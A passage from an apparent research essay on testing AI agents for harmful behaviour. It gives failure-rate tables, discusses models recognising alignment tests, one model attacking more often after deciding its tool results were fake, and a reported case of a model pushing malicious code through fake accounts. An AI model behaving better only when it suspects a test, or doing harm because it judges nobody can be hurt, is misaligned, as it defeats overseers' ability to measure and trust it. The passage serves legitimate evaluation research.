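| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
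| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, so it might go further where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason. However, Anthropic's newer models suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, but identified the test's purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. A tester therefore can't discard the runs in which a model mentions a test and trust the rest.

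XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether the newer models behave as they do because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the behaviour to better alignment. I think that is the right conclusion from these runs, because both explanations predict the same low rates.

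Recognizing a test can also raise the measured failure rate. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more often because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such failures, because models sometimes reach the same conclusion in real use, as Mythos 5 did in July.

### Better generators and the missing distribution

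Read optimistically, this evidence suggests that the methods also work for agents built on language models and mainly need better generators. Agent-specific attacks found twice as many failures as chatbot-style ones, a trained auditor found failures that Petri missed, and real codebases made audits harder to spot. I find this convincing for failure search, because a person can check each candidate failure.

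On a pessimistic reading, testers without a scenario distribution can find failures but can't estimate risk. Better generators don't solve this problem, since a higher harm score under a better auditor doesn't measure how often the model would do harm in use. For deliberate attacks there may be no stable distribution, because attackers repeat whatever works, as Go players did with the ring attack.

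For ordinary use, past conversations do provide a distribution of requests, at least for the company that holds them, so the pessimistic reading goes too far. Jones and colleagues also suggest applying their forecast to live traffic after release, to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. This would reduce the need to guess the distribution, but the model would already be in use.
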